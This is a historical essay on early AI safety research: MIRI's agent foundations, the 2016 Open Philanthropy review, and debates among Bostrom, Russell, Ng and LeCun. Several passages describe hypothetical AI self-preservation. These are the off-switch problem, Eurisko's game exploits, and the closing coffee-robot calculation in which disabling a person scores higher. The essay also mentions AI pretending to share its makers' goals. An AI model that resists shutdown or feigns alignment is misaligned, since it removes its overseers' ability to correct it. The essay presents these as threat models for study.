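
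Koch and Peterson studied methods rather than values, estimating how many papers used each of the main machine-learning techniques between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks took off in 2013, while work on the alternatives stayed roughly flat even though the field was growing fast. They call the outcome a monoculture and partly blame benchmarks. If researchers are judged by record scores, the safest career choice is to slightly improve the current best system. That left little room for unfashionable ideas, whether or not they concerned safety.

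### What employers rewarded

A doctoral student who spent two years on a question that reviewers did not recognise was taking a serious risk. Birhane and colleagues note that institutions use acceptance at NeurIPS and ICML to evaluate researchers. In 2022, the safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside estimated that the median doctoral student at a top American university led two papers at the main conferences in five or six years. Those who became professors at such universities typically had at least eight papers when they graduated.

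The companies hired from the same research community and largely kept its standards. Google made a $44 million deal with Hinton and his students within months of their ImageNet result. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start its AI laboratory. According to Koch and Peterson, company researchers routinely published papers and released code and benchmarks, which kept universities working on questions that interested the companies and training the companies' future staff.

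There is less evidence about what was rewarded inside companies, because they rarely disclose how they decide on promotions. Several people at Apple, Google and Microsoft told Koch and Peterson that large companies had narrowed the field to scaling. A senior Apple scientist said scaling was appealing because more data and computation might bring diminishing gains, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. DeepMind was a partial exception, since its founders asked applicants for their views on AGI and its dangers, but like other companies they wanted people who could build systems.

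### Why builders distrusted theory

Machine learning had not always been so wary of mathematics. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a way to prove that a program will probably learn a rule that is approximately correct. In the simplest case, the program picks one rule from a finite set of H candidates, and the rule it picks fits all its training examples. If the examples are independent and typical of what comes later, the rule's error rate on new cases will be at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, as long as the number of examples m is large enough:

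m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 1,000 candidate rules, 231 examples are enough to be 99% sure of an error rate of at most 5%. This useful guarantee applies to a program that somebody can run. In the 1990s researchers adopted support vector machines, a rival to neural networks, partly because they combined good scores with guarantees.

The formula gives no useful guarantee for AlexNet. If a computer stores each of the 60 million weights as a 32-bit number, ln H is about 1.3 billion, and guaranteeing an error rate of 15% would take almost 9 billion photographs, but the Toronto researchers had 1.2 million. Theorists had more refined tools, but none had predicted AlexNet's success. Engineers could make excellent progress without the theorem, even though it was true.

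Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, thought this had gone too far. In December 2017 he and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received an award at NIPS for a paper published ten years earlier. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that he said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy". In his view, researchers had collected tricks that worked but could not explain why they worked. He recalled that in 2007 the conference's "rigor police" had kept him and Recht honest about what they could prove.

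Many in the audience seem to have agreed. The *Science* report that Goldstein (2018) reposted in *Completely OT* mentions a 40-second ovation. In the same report, also quoted by MindBlog (2018), the Google researcher François Chollet complained that people relied on "folklore and magic spells". He said, for example, that researchers had pet methods for setting the learning rate but did not know why one worked better than another.

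In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun, by then the head of Facebook's AI research, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He thought demanding theory first was dangerous because it had already led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. The networks had worked in practice, but nobody could prove that their training would settle on a good solution, so researchers preferred methods with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

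Recent history supported LeCun's argument. A researcher who had seen good work rejected for lack of a proof, and later seen it succeed, was unlikely to welcome a group that mainly produced proofs. But his argument is strongest where people can recover from failures and learn from them, as engineers did when they built better steam boilers after early ones exploded. MIRI was worried about a machine whose first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it.

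Rahimi and LeCun disagreed about less than it seemed. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that he did not think the problem was a lack of theory, and that "math for math's sake won't help". He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would help newcomers understand what experts had learned by trial and error. One of his proposals was to remove parts of a system one at a time to see what each does, much as the Toronto team had done with AlexNet's layers. So even the best-known critic of the field's habits wanted a better understanding of existing systems, not a theory of ideal reasoners.

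These habits had changed little by 2020. In a paper that year, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, presented variations on it that scored better. He offered no explanation and credited their success to "divine benevolence". Chollet later told Koch and Peterson that people in the field build systems and compare them on benchmarks, which he called engineering rather than science.

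In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019) gave builders a more general reason to distrust clever ideas. He argued that over 70 years, general methods that make use of more computation had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the problem, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to overlook this, he wrote, because the price changes little during a typical project. In chess, one of his examples, many researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and were dismayed in 1997 when a machine relying on massive search beat Kasparov.

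That machine was Deep Blue, which Yudkowsky and colleagues had used to illustrate what someone might learn by inspecting a program's design. Sutton concluded from it that the details of a design matter less than how well it uses computation. His essay is about performance and has no bearing on whether a powerful system will be safe. It also leaves room for mathematics, since a general method can have a theory. But someone who accepted his argument would expect any safety scheme that relied on a carefully designed mind to lose out to a larger network.

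### Advice for safety researchers

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted safety researchers to use these habits instead of fighting them. They first advised defining a metric before starting on a problem. A good metric is automatic and inexpensive to run, so that people can try an idea, see a small improvement and try again. They were suspicious of metrics that need human judges, who are slow, expensive and inconsistent. This is sound advice for measuring how often a classifier fails on unusual images, but it is harder to follow for alignment, where a person's judgement may be the only standard for whether a system did what its user wanted.

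They also advised working on real deep learning systems and not expecting much from theory. They pointed out that researchers in the 1980s had treated computer vision as applied mathematics, and that many brilliant people had failed to solve it that way. In deep learning, running an experiment is nearly always faster than working out the result in advance, and most ideas that sound reasonable fail.

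Their third point was about what lasts. A new technique can make most earlier ones worthless, as AlexNet did in computer vision. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still be useful in 2022, but could have built a dataset or trained students who later became professors. By this reasoning, MIRI's mistake was less that it started early than that it spent the time on theory. (Safety researchers did build many benchmarks later.)

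Hendrycks and Woodside, who were on the safety side themselves, thought machine-learning researchers disliked the safety community partly because it complained a lot and had contributed little good work. By Hendrycks's count, only about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS in 2021 were related to safety, even broadly defined. Their view of the field's attitude was an impression, but both knew the field from the inside and had no reason to exaggerate its hostility to them.

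One reader objected that this was the wrong conclusion to draw from the history. Learning from data had beaten theory at improving performance, the reader argued, but that did not show it was better at making systems safe. Safety might require giving up some performance, just as privacy rules deprive a system of useful data. The reader added that people had used theory alone to identify some failures before they appeared in real systems, and that plenty of researchers were already doing experiments.

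The reader is right that performance and safety are different goals, and theory did come first in at least one good example. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that a machine might pretend to share its makers' goals, years before any system could do this, and experimenters saw a version of it in a language model in 2024. The reader's own example, attacks on image classifiers, is less convincing, because researchers at Google and elsewhere found by experiment in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can fool a network, and the explanations came afterwards.

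Even when theorists identified a problem first, they gave builders a warning but no method for solving it. Builders could start working on the problem only once they had a system that showed it, and nobody had such a system in 2012.

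## 2013–2017: how machine-learning researchers judged MIRI's mathematics

In 2013, MIRI changed its name and made technical research its main activity. For the next few years, most of that research was mathematics about how an ideal reasoner should think and decide, a programme MIRI called agent foundations. Few outsiders studied the results until 2016, when a foundation considering a grant asked twelve researchers to review them.

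### What agent foundations studied

MIRI's researchers asked how a machine should learn about a world that it is part of, and how it should choose when others can predict its choice. They also asked how confident it should be about facts it has not had time to work out, and how it could trust a successor more capable than itself. They began with idealised machines and left the limits of real computers for later. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) explained that they imagined designing a safe AI on a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for problems they could not solve even with that much computing power.

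Much of the work used formal logic because it was the best-developed language for stating facts such as "this program outputs 7". Some readers took this to mean that MIRI expected AI to reason by proving theorems, but Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, thought practical systems would almost certainly not work that way. He argued that any general AI will have to draw conclusions without enough time to work everything out, and that people are unlikely to make such a machine reliable unless they understand the principles behind its reasoning. Engineers already had probability theory for uncertainty about things a system has not observed, but they had no comparable theory for things it could work out with more time.

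Decision-making raised the same difficulty. Suppose two copies of one program play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Because they run the same calculation, they will make the same choice. To choose well, the program has to work out what would follow from each choice, although one is mathematically impossible and the program hasn't yet computed which.

### The probability of an unknown digit

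Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of π would sensibly give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7, because there are ten digits and none seems favoured. Standard probability theory does not allow this. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the reasoner must be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the probability has to be 0.

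In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a weaker standard, which they explained using a stock market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the claim, so 10 cents means 10%. Each day the reasoner sets prices, trading programs buy and sell at those prices, and a slow process publishes a few more proved theorems.

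The standard is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. "Efficiently computable" means that the time a trader needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On day 50, a program that needs n³ steps takes 125,000 of them, whereas one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about a quadrillion and does not qualify. A trader's wealth is

wealth = cash + $1 × (number of shares held in true claims)

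where shares it has sold count as negative. Many claims are still undecided on any given day, so the definition considers every combination of true and false that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its wealth can grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues applied this to π using a list of digit positions that soon become too large for anyone to reach. The first three are 3, 7 and 61, but the fourth has more digits than there are atoms in the universe. They assumed that no efficient shortcut reveals the digits of π at these positions, so that 7s turn up one time in ten whichever claims a trader picks.

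Suppose the market keeps charging 15 cents for "this digit is a 7". A trader can sell one share at a time, waiting for each claim to settle before selling the next. After 1,000 claims, it has taken in $150 and paid out about $100, making a profit of about $50. If the price stays at 6 cents, the trader buys instead, spending $60 and collecting about $100. Either way, the profit keeps growing, while the losses from an unlucky run at the start stay limited. So if no such trader can exploit the market, its price for new claims must get ever closer to 10 cents. Once a proof settles a digit, the price of the claim about that digit goes to $1 or zero.

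The same reasoning keeps the prices consistent with one another. For any position there are ten claims, one for each possible digit, and exactly one is true. If the ten prices add up to $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each, pay out $1 and keep 10 cents whatever the digit is. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the theory, gives the general argument that if an efficient method can find a mathematical pattern the prices do not reflect, a trader can use it to make money, so the prices must come to reflect the pattern.

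Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can set such prices. Each day it combines a growing list of trading programs into one large trader, and finds prices at which that trader would buy or sell almost nothing. Such prices exist because the definition requires traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change. Someone could write a claim that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Without the smoothness requirement, a trader could buy that claim whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so it would trade at every price. A trader whose orders change smoothly can't go from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither.

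From this one standard they derived ten other properties that philosophers and computer scientists had wanted from a theory of this kind. The result was elegant, but it guaranteed only long-run behavior. The price eventually approaches 10 cents, but the theorem doesn't specify when. Someone could even set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still meet the standard. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

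### A machine that trusts its own reasoning

The problem of self-trust came from Yudkowsky's picture of a machine that repeatedly rewrites itself. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that version safe. If the new version also acts on proofs, the old one has to prove that whatever the new one proves is true. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency, so the program cannot prove this about a successor that uses the same logic.

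Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, a specialist in proof-checking software, built a partial solution to this problem in 2015. Each version of the program reasons with slightly stronger assumptions than the next. A program that starts with ten extra assumptions, each stating that another extremely large set exists, can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight, and so on until none are left. Logical induction avoids the problem by not requiring proof. A reasoner that uses it comes to expect that its future beliefs will be more accurate than its present ones, much as people do.

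### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate. Karnofsky, now Open Philanthropy's executive director, had advised against donating to MIRI in 2012. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five particularly noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with uncertainty about mathematical facts, and the other was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-trust.

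Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. The foundation also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who had moved to the foundation from FHI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety. The advisers and the foundation's staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

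No outside reviewer saw logical induction, the result MIRI considered the most impressive, because it was still unpublished and MIRI had asked the foundation to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Dewey assessed it.

Overall, the reviewers considered the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce work comparable to everything under review in one to three years, and that a supervised student would be substantially faster. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015, though the five items were only a sample of its output. The advisers generally did not believe solving these problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the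 industrial revolution did.

The detailed reasons are in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One of the papers, "Inductive Coherence", described a way to give mathematical claims probabilities that fit the logical links between them. An outside reviewer pointed out that the algorithm's running time was doubly exponential. If it needs 2^(2^n) steps, going from n = 5 to n = 6 raises the number of steps from about 4 billion to about 18 billion billion. The reviewer also suspected that nobody using the algorithm could tell how far its current estimate was from its final one. A second outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not.

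One adviser's objection was more about safety. "Inductive Coherence" dealt with eventually recognising patterns, which makes a reasoner stronger but not necessarily safer. Even a system that will eventually be right can be dangerously overconfident when it has to act, while one that misses patterns may be harmless if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. The same objection applies to logical induction.

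As an example of better research, the adviser mentioned recent work on Q-learning, a popular method for training systems by reward. Q-learning systematically overestimates how good a situation is. Researchers had corrected this with a version called double Q-learning, which also improved the performance of deep learning systems. They had found a fault in a method that people were using, and anyone could measure the improvement.

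Fallenstein and Kumar's paper got a much better reception. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected real AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb instead of proofs. The other adviser who read it was also sceptical that the problem would matter in practice, but considered the paper a meaningful step and about as promising as other safety research.

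Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI often communicated in an idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way, and that this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on the risks for fear of being associated with MIRI. MIRI also had little contact with universities, and only one staff member, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience with machine learning. These were Open Philanthropy's impressions, not measurements, but it dealt with both groups and had decided to fund MIRI anyway.

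The advisers were not neutral, because all four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed a different agenda based on existing machine learning. But they already took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, so hostility to the subject cannot explain their verdict.

The foundation gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It credited MIRI with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did. It was also unsure of its own judgement, partly because Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

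### MIRI's side

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as "reasonable". It had expected as much. Before the reviews, Soares had estimated how likely an outside reviewer was to rate each of four papers good, "meh" or bad:

| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | correct but unexciting |
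| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | adds little; gaps in the proofs |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | very mixed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 10% | 65% | 25% | impressive |

Soares predicted the general mood correctly but got some details wrong. He had given one paper only a 10% chance of a good review, and it received the most praise. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the "Asymptotic Convergence" result incorrect. A reviewer found problems in the proof of its main theorem but suspected the proof could be fixed. MIRI then published clarifications.

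MIRI had warned the foundation that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was right, the negative reviews were weak evidence against the work, but outsiders also had very little they could use to tell good work from bad.

Yudkowsky thought reviewers might miss progress because safety techniques that worked in practice would have very simple cores, and reviewers who had not spent years on the problem would think they could have come up with them. His example was the off switch. An AI with a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Armstrong of FHI had proposed adjusting the goal so that the AI would gain nothing by stopping them. The proposal failed, but Yudkowsky thought it was still conceptual progress, because students who knew of it would not build a powerful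 machine without first solving the problem.

Soares also thought that two of the papers were more valuable together. "Inductive Coherence" was about logical relationships, such as the probabilities of the ten possible digits adding up to 1, while "Asymptotic Convergence" was about frequencies, such as each digit turning up a tenth of the time. The simple methods for achieving each turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to reconcile them led to logical induction. The two papers were therefore steps towards a better theorem, but this does not answer the objection that the theorem would be of no use to people training neural networks.

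Soares agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected machine-learning researchers to do it anyway. He thought MIRI could add more by taking on questions that did not suit universities or established methods. He was also more pessimistic than the advisers about making powerful systems safe without a principled understanding of their reasoning, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. A MIRI staff member later described this as a bet. MIRI, which had a budget of about $2 million a year, did not believe that anyone could align deep learning systems, so it had looked for a kind of AI that would be easier to align and hoped to redirect the field toward it, though it expected that it would probably fail.

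In May 2016, MIRI announced a second agenda, on the safety of systems descended from existing machine learning, and planned to spend a significant part of its research time on it. Open Philanthropy did not review this agenda thoroughly because very little work on it existed yet, but it doubted that MIRI would have much of an advantage in this area. MIRI set the agenda aside the following year.

### Dewey's assessment and a larger grant

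Dewey, who led the foundation's work on technical AI safety, set out his own view of agent foundations in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that people might at some point be unable to correct a very capable AI, that some plausible design mistakes would then be catastrophic, and that its makers therefore ought to understand what it was doing. But he doubted that MIRI's mathematics would provide that understanding. He gave a mature version of it about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if they had little other alignment research to draw on, and about a 10% chance if they had a reasonable amount.

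He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect learner with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI hoped its mathematics would do much more than inspire researchers.

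Dewey also pointed out that AI researchers had taken up other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to specify human values and how to build a machine that accepts correction. He reasoned that they would probably have ignored those too if MIRI's style had been the main obstacle. The few philosophers he knew to have seriously studied MIRI's decision theory thought well of it, yet it had won little support in their profession. He thought this showed that specialists can overlook good work by outsiders, but he considered that less likely for agent foundations, because the 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers accurately before criticising them.

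He preferred research on training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This approach suited existing methods, and he thought that if it had serious flaws, some of them would probably show up early, in weaker systems. He was about 75% confident that this kind of research was more promising than MIRI's.

Soares replied with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This seemingly small decision was still a major source of security holes decades later. He feared that AI developers would make similar choices early and be unable to undo them, and he hoped that basic theory would help engineers as the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon had. The example shows that early design choices matter, but it doesn't show that a theory of ideal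 reasoning would have caught this mistake.

Dewey still wanted somebody to do the work, because few others would and a 10% chance of being very useful was worth paying for. Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was two and a half times as much per year as the first grant, and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. In 2016 the foundation had found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial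 chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how much the research differed from other safety work.

A foundation that makes many grants can reasonably fund research with a small chance of a large benefit, but a doctoral student usually can't risk their only thesis on it.

### How the judgement looks now

MIRI has moved away from agent foundations. In 2018 it began keeping most of its new research private, and in 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research and parted with its agent foundations team. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues for an international halt to developing more powerful AI.

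MIRI changed course because it thought alignment research of any kind was unlikely to succeed in time, not because deep learning had proved easy to align. Its retreat supports the reviewers' doubts about agent foundations, but it is no evidence that the methods they preferred will be enough.

The reviewers' assumption about deep learning has held up well so far. Halfway through the 20 years they had in mind, which end in 2036, the most capable AI systems are all neural networks, and no developer is known to have used logical induction to build or check one.

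Many people in AI safety came to share the reviewers' preference for experiments. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine were concerned that the field had relied too much on certain theoretical arguments about AI risk, and two interviewees criticised MIRI's research for depending on idealised models such as AIXI. One interviewee, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, thought that past theory-only projects had not worked well and that current ones would not either.

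Ajeya Cotra objected to MIRI's secrecy, which came from its old worry about helping others build more powerful AI. She took the secrecy as a sign that the results were not very good, because the researchers had received little outside criticism and would have been more tempted to share impressive findings. The 17 were not representative and included nobody from MIRI, although McLean had approached some of its staff.

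Evan Hubinger defended MIRI in the same interviews. He argued that theory had been the best anyone could do before there were capable general-purpose models to experiment on, though he now thought the best work was all empirical. His argument holds for language models, but researchers could already experiment on smaller learning systems, and double Q-learning shows that they could find and correct a fault that way.

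Agent foundations still has supporters. One researcher whom MIRI used to fund considers the field's broad goals essential to any serious approach to alignment, and regrets that many people wrote off agent foundations entirely because MIRI admitted defeat. The researcher also thinks MIRI missed an opportunity to do much more, because it was poorly organised, paid too little attention to earlier research and was something of an echo chamber. The researcher proposes a separate community of theorists, with its own conferences and laboratories, and with experiments designed to test their hypotheses.

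## 2014–2017: the public dispute and the restatement of safety as machine-learning problems

Few machine-learning researchers read MIRI's mathematical work, but by 2015 most had probably heard some version of the argument behind it. They heard it from newspapers, from Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence*, and from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whose textbook many of them had studied.

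### Russell, Bostrom and the newspapers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, began speaking publicly about losing control of AI in 2013, on a panel at one of the field's main conferences. In April 2014 he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

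Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out a few months later. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), says the book was not meant to be deeply original. Bostrom applied the methods of analytic philosophy to ideas that had developed on the margins of academia, many of them at the Singularity Institute.

The profile discusses Eurisko, a program that taught itself a naval war game in 1981. It fielded thousands of small ships that could not move, most of them expendable, and won a national tournament. The other players insisted on new rules, but Eurisko won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. Bostrom asked what such a program would do if it were far more intelligent than people and had access to the internet. Even if its only goal were to win a game, it might gather resources and prevent anyone from turning it off.

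Bostrom also expected little warning. He thought researchers might work for decades to match the intelligence of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot, and find that a genius was only a small step further, because the brains of a village idiot and a genius are almost identical. He feared that learning to control such a machine would take longer than building it. He wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

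The book became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates recommended the book. AI researchers were much less impressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss the matter so early because AI was "eons away".

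Etzioni agreed that the field would one day have to face these questions, and had written a short paper on them himself decades earlier. He thought most of the disagreement was about timing, and that nobody responsible expected anything like real AI within five or ten years. He accepted that he might be wrong, but he wanted evidence. In 2015 Bostrom had arguments and a few toy examples, but no system that behaved as he feared.

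The publicity may also have done some harm. Bostrom (2015) complains in *A Difficult Topic* that people turn any complex new idea into a familiar cliché and feel they must discuss science fiction whenever machine intelligence comes up. Researchers who knew the argument only from such coverage could easily attack the clichéd version.

### Why some AI researchers became more concerned

About five years after the AAAI panel of 2008–09, its co-chair Bart Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had found warnings about AI too alarmist, partly because they came from outside the field. He now saw a change of mood among "a good fraction of AI researchers", who thought progress was speeding up dramatically.

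His main reason was that machines were starting to see and hear. For 50 years, researchers had developed methods for planning, reasoning and making decisions on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but no system could. Even Stanley, the self-driving car that Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind", in Selman's word. Once a network could recognise what was in front of a camera, engineers could connect it to the existing planning methods, and Selman expected the combination to make a major difference.

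He also inferred from deep learning's success that hardware alone might revive other old ideas. Deep learning's core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computation and data to succeed. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were now spending on a scale unprecedented in the field.

Khatchadourian gave an example of how quickly expectations could fail. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing a picture would be among the hardest tasks for a machine and would take at least another twenty years of basic research. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network was only associating objects with words and did not understand the picture. Tom Mitchell, who had left the AAAI panel mainly worried about privacy, no longer felt that there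 were "gaping holes" in what researchers knew.

All this weakened the assumption that powerful AI was too far away to matter, which had been the closest thing to a reason in the panel's report, but it did not show that powerful AI would be dangerous. Selman still listed large gaps. For instance, a reader told that a ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows at once that "it" means the table, but machines of the time could not make that inference.

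Selman also found no agreement on what to do. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 could physically contain their experiments, but a ban on AI techniques would also affect useful products, because self-driving cars need the same autonomy as military drones. He preferred safeguards built into the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI program that monitors the first.

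### Puerto Rico and the first large grants

In January 2015 Tegmark brought the two sides together at a closed meeting in Puerto Rico. He headed the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, and invited AI researchers, legal scholars and people from the safety community. He told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. Tegmark said that by the time Bostrom spoke, people were ready to listen to one another.

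The meeting produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Many prominent researchers signed it, and by mid-2016 it had 8,600 signatures. The wording was easy to endorse, even for researchers who did not believe that AI might kill everyone. The signatures are therefore good evidence that supporting safety had become respectable, but weak evidence that the signers worried about extinction.

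Musk pledged $10 million for research. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* says the institute awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams, which had published 43 peer-reviewed papers by the end of 2016. The awards averaged about $192,000 a team. Open Philanthropy, which had itself contributed $1,186,000, reviewed the results in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*. It noted that many projects ran for three years at around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost.

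The money paid for very different kinds of work. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind studied how to keep human interruptions from affecting what a learning system learns, which continued Armstrong's earlier work on the off switch. The institute's list of papers also included MIRI's paper on logical induction and a paper on estimating probabilities in complicated models. The institute included the latter because its method might allow guarantees of accuracy.

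Open Philanthropy thought the programme had led researchers in neighbouring areas to consider what they could do about safety, and had made the subject look more legitimate. But it had also become more worried about proposals that mentioned safety but described work the applicants would have done anyway. It named no examples and could not say how common this was. Any new source of money tempts applicants to do this, and broad terms like "robust" make it easier.

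### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had served on the AAAI panel and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known objection. In March 2016 he told a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

Ng had explained the comparison a year earlier in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said people might one day colonise Mars and die there from overcrowding and pollution. If someone asked how he could not care about those deaths, his answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he could see no path to that from the software he and his colleagues were building, and so no way to do useful work on the problem.

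He supported this with an example from his own field. English–Chinese translation programs had trained on nearly all the parallel text in the world and still translated much worse than people, who could read only a small fraction of it in a lifetime. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. In the meantime, he was more concerned that machines would displace workers faster than farm machinery and factory automation had.

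Russell replied with a story from physics, which he told AI researchers as a warning. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had shown how much energy atoms contain, called the idea of using it "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk in annoyance and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell agreed with Ng that human-level AI would need further breakthroughs, but he told Khatchadourian that these "can happen overnight" and that companies were spending billions of dollars to achieve them.

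The story of Rutherford and Szilard shows that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to when a breakthrough will come. It cannot show that a breakthrough in AI was near, since other experts have correctly said that something was a long way off. It also addresses only the half of Ng's objection that concerned timing. The other half was that nobody knew how to work on the problem productively.

### LeCun and the instinct for self-preservation

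Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, thought human-level AI was decades away, but his main objection did not depend on that. In a magazine feature, *Inside the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), he argued that much of the harm people do comes from basic evolved drives to survive, reproduce and avoid pain. He said robots would have no instinct for self-preservation "unless we build it into them", and engineers could choose to build in something like empathy instead.

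In a half-joking Facebook post of February 2016, he also wrote that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He saw no reason why engineers would be that careless with AI when they aren't with cars.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, pointed out that the people he knew in the safety community feared machines that would do harm as a side effect, and that none of them were worried about malevolent machines. He quoted Russell's explanation, which applies to optimisation in general. If a system controls n quantities and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a program runs a factory, its objective is profit, and every tonne of waste dumped in the river saves one dollar. The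 best plan under that objective is to dump all of it, even if the total saving is trivial, because the objective doesn't include the state of the river.

Russell later made the same point about self-preservation with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose it gets 1 point for the coffee, a person might switch it off on the way with probability p, and it can press a button that disables that person first:

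- leave the person alone: expected points = 1 − p
- press the button: expected points = 1

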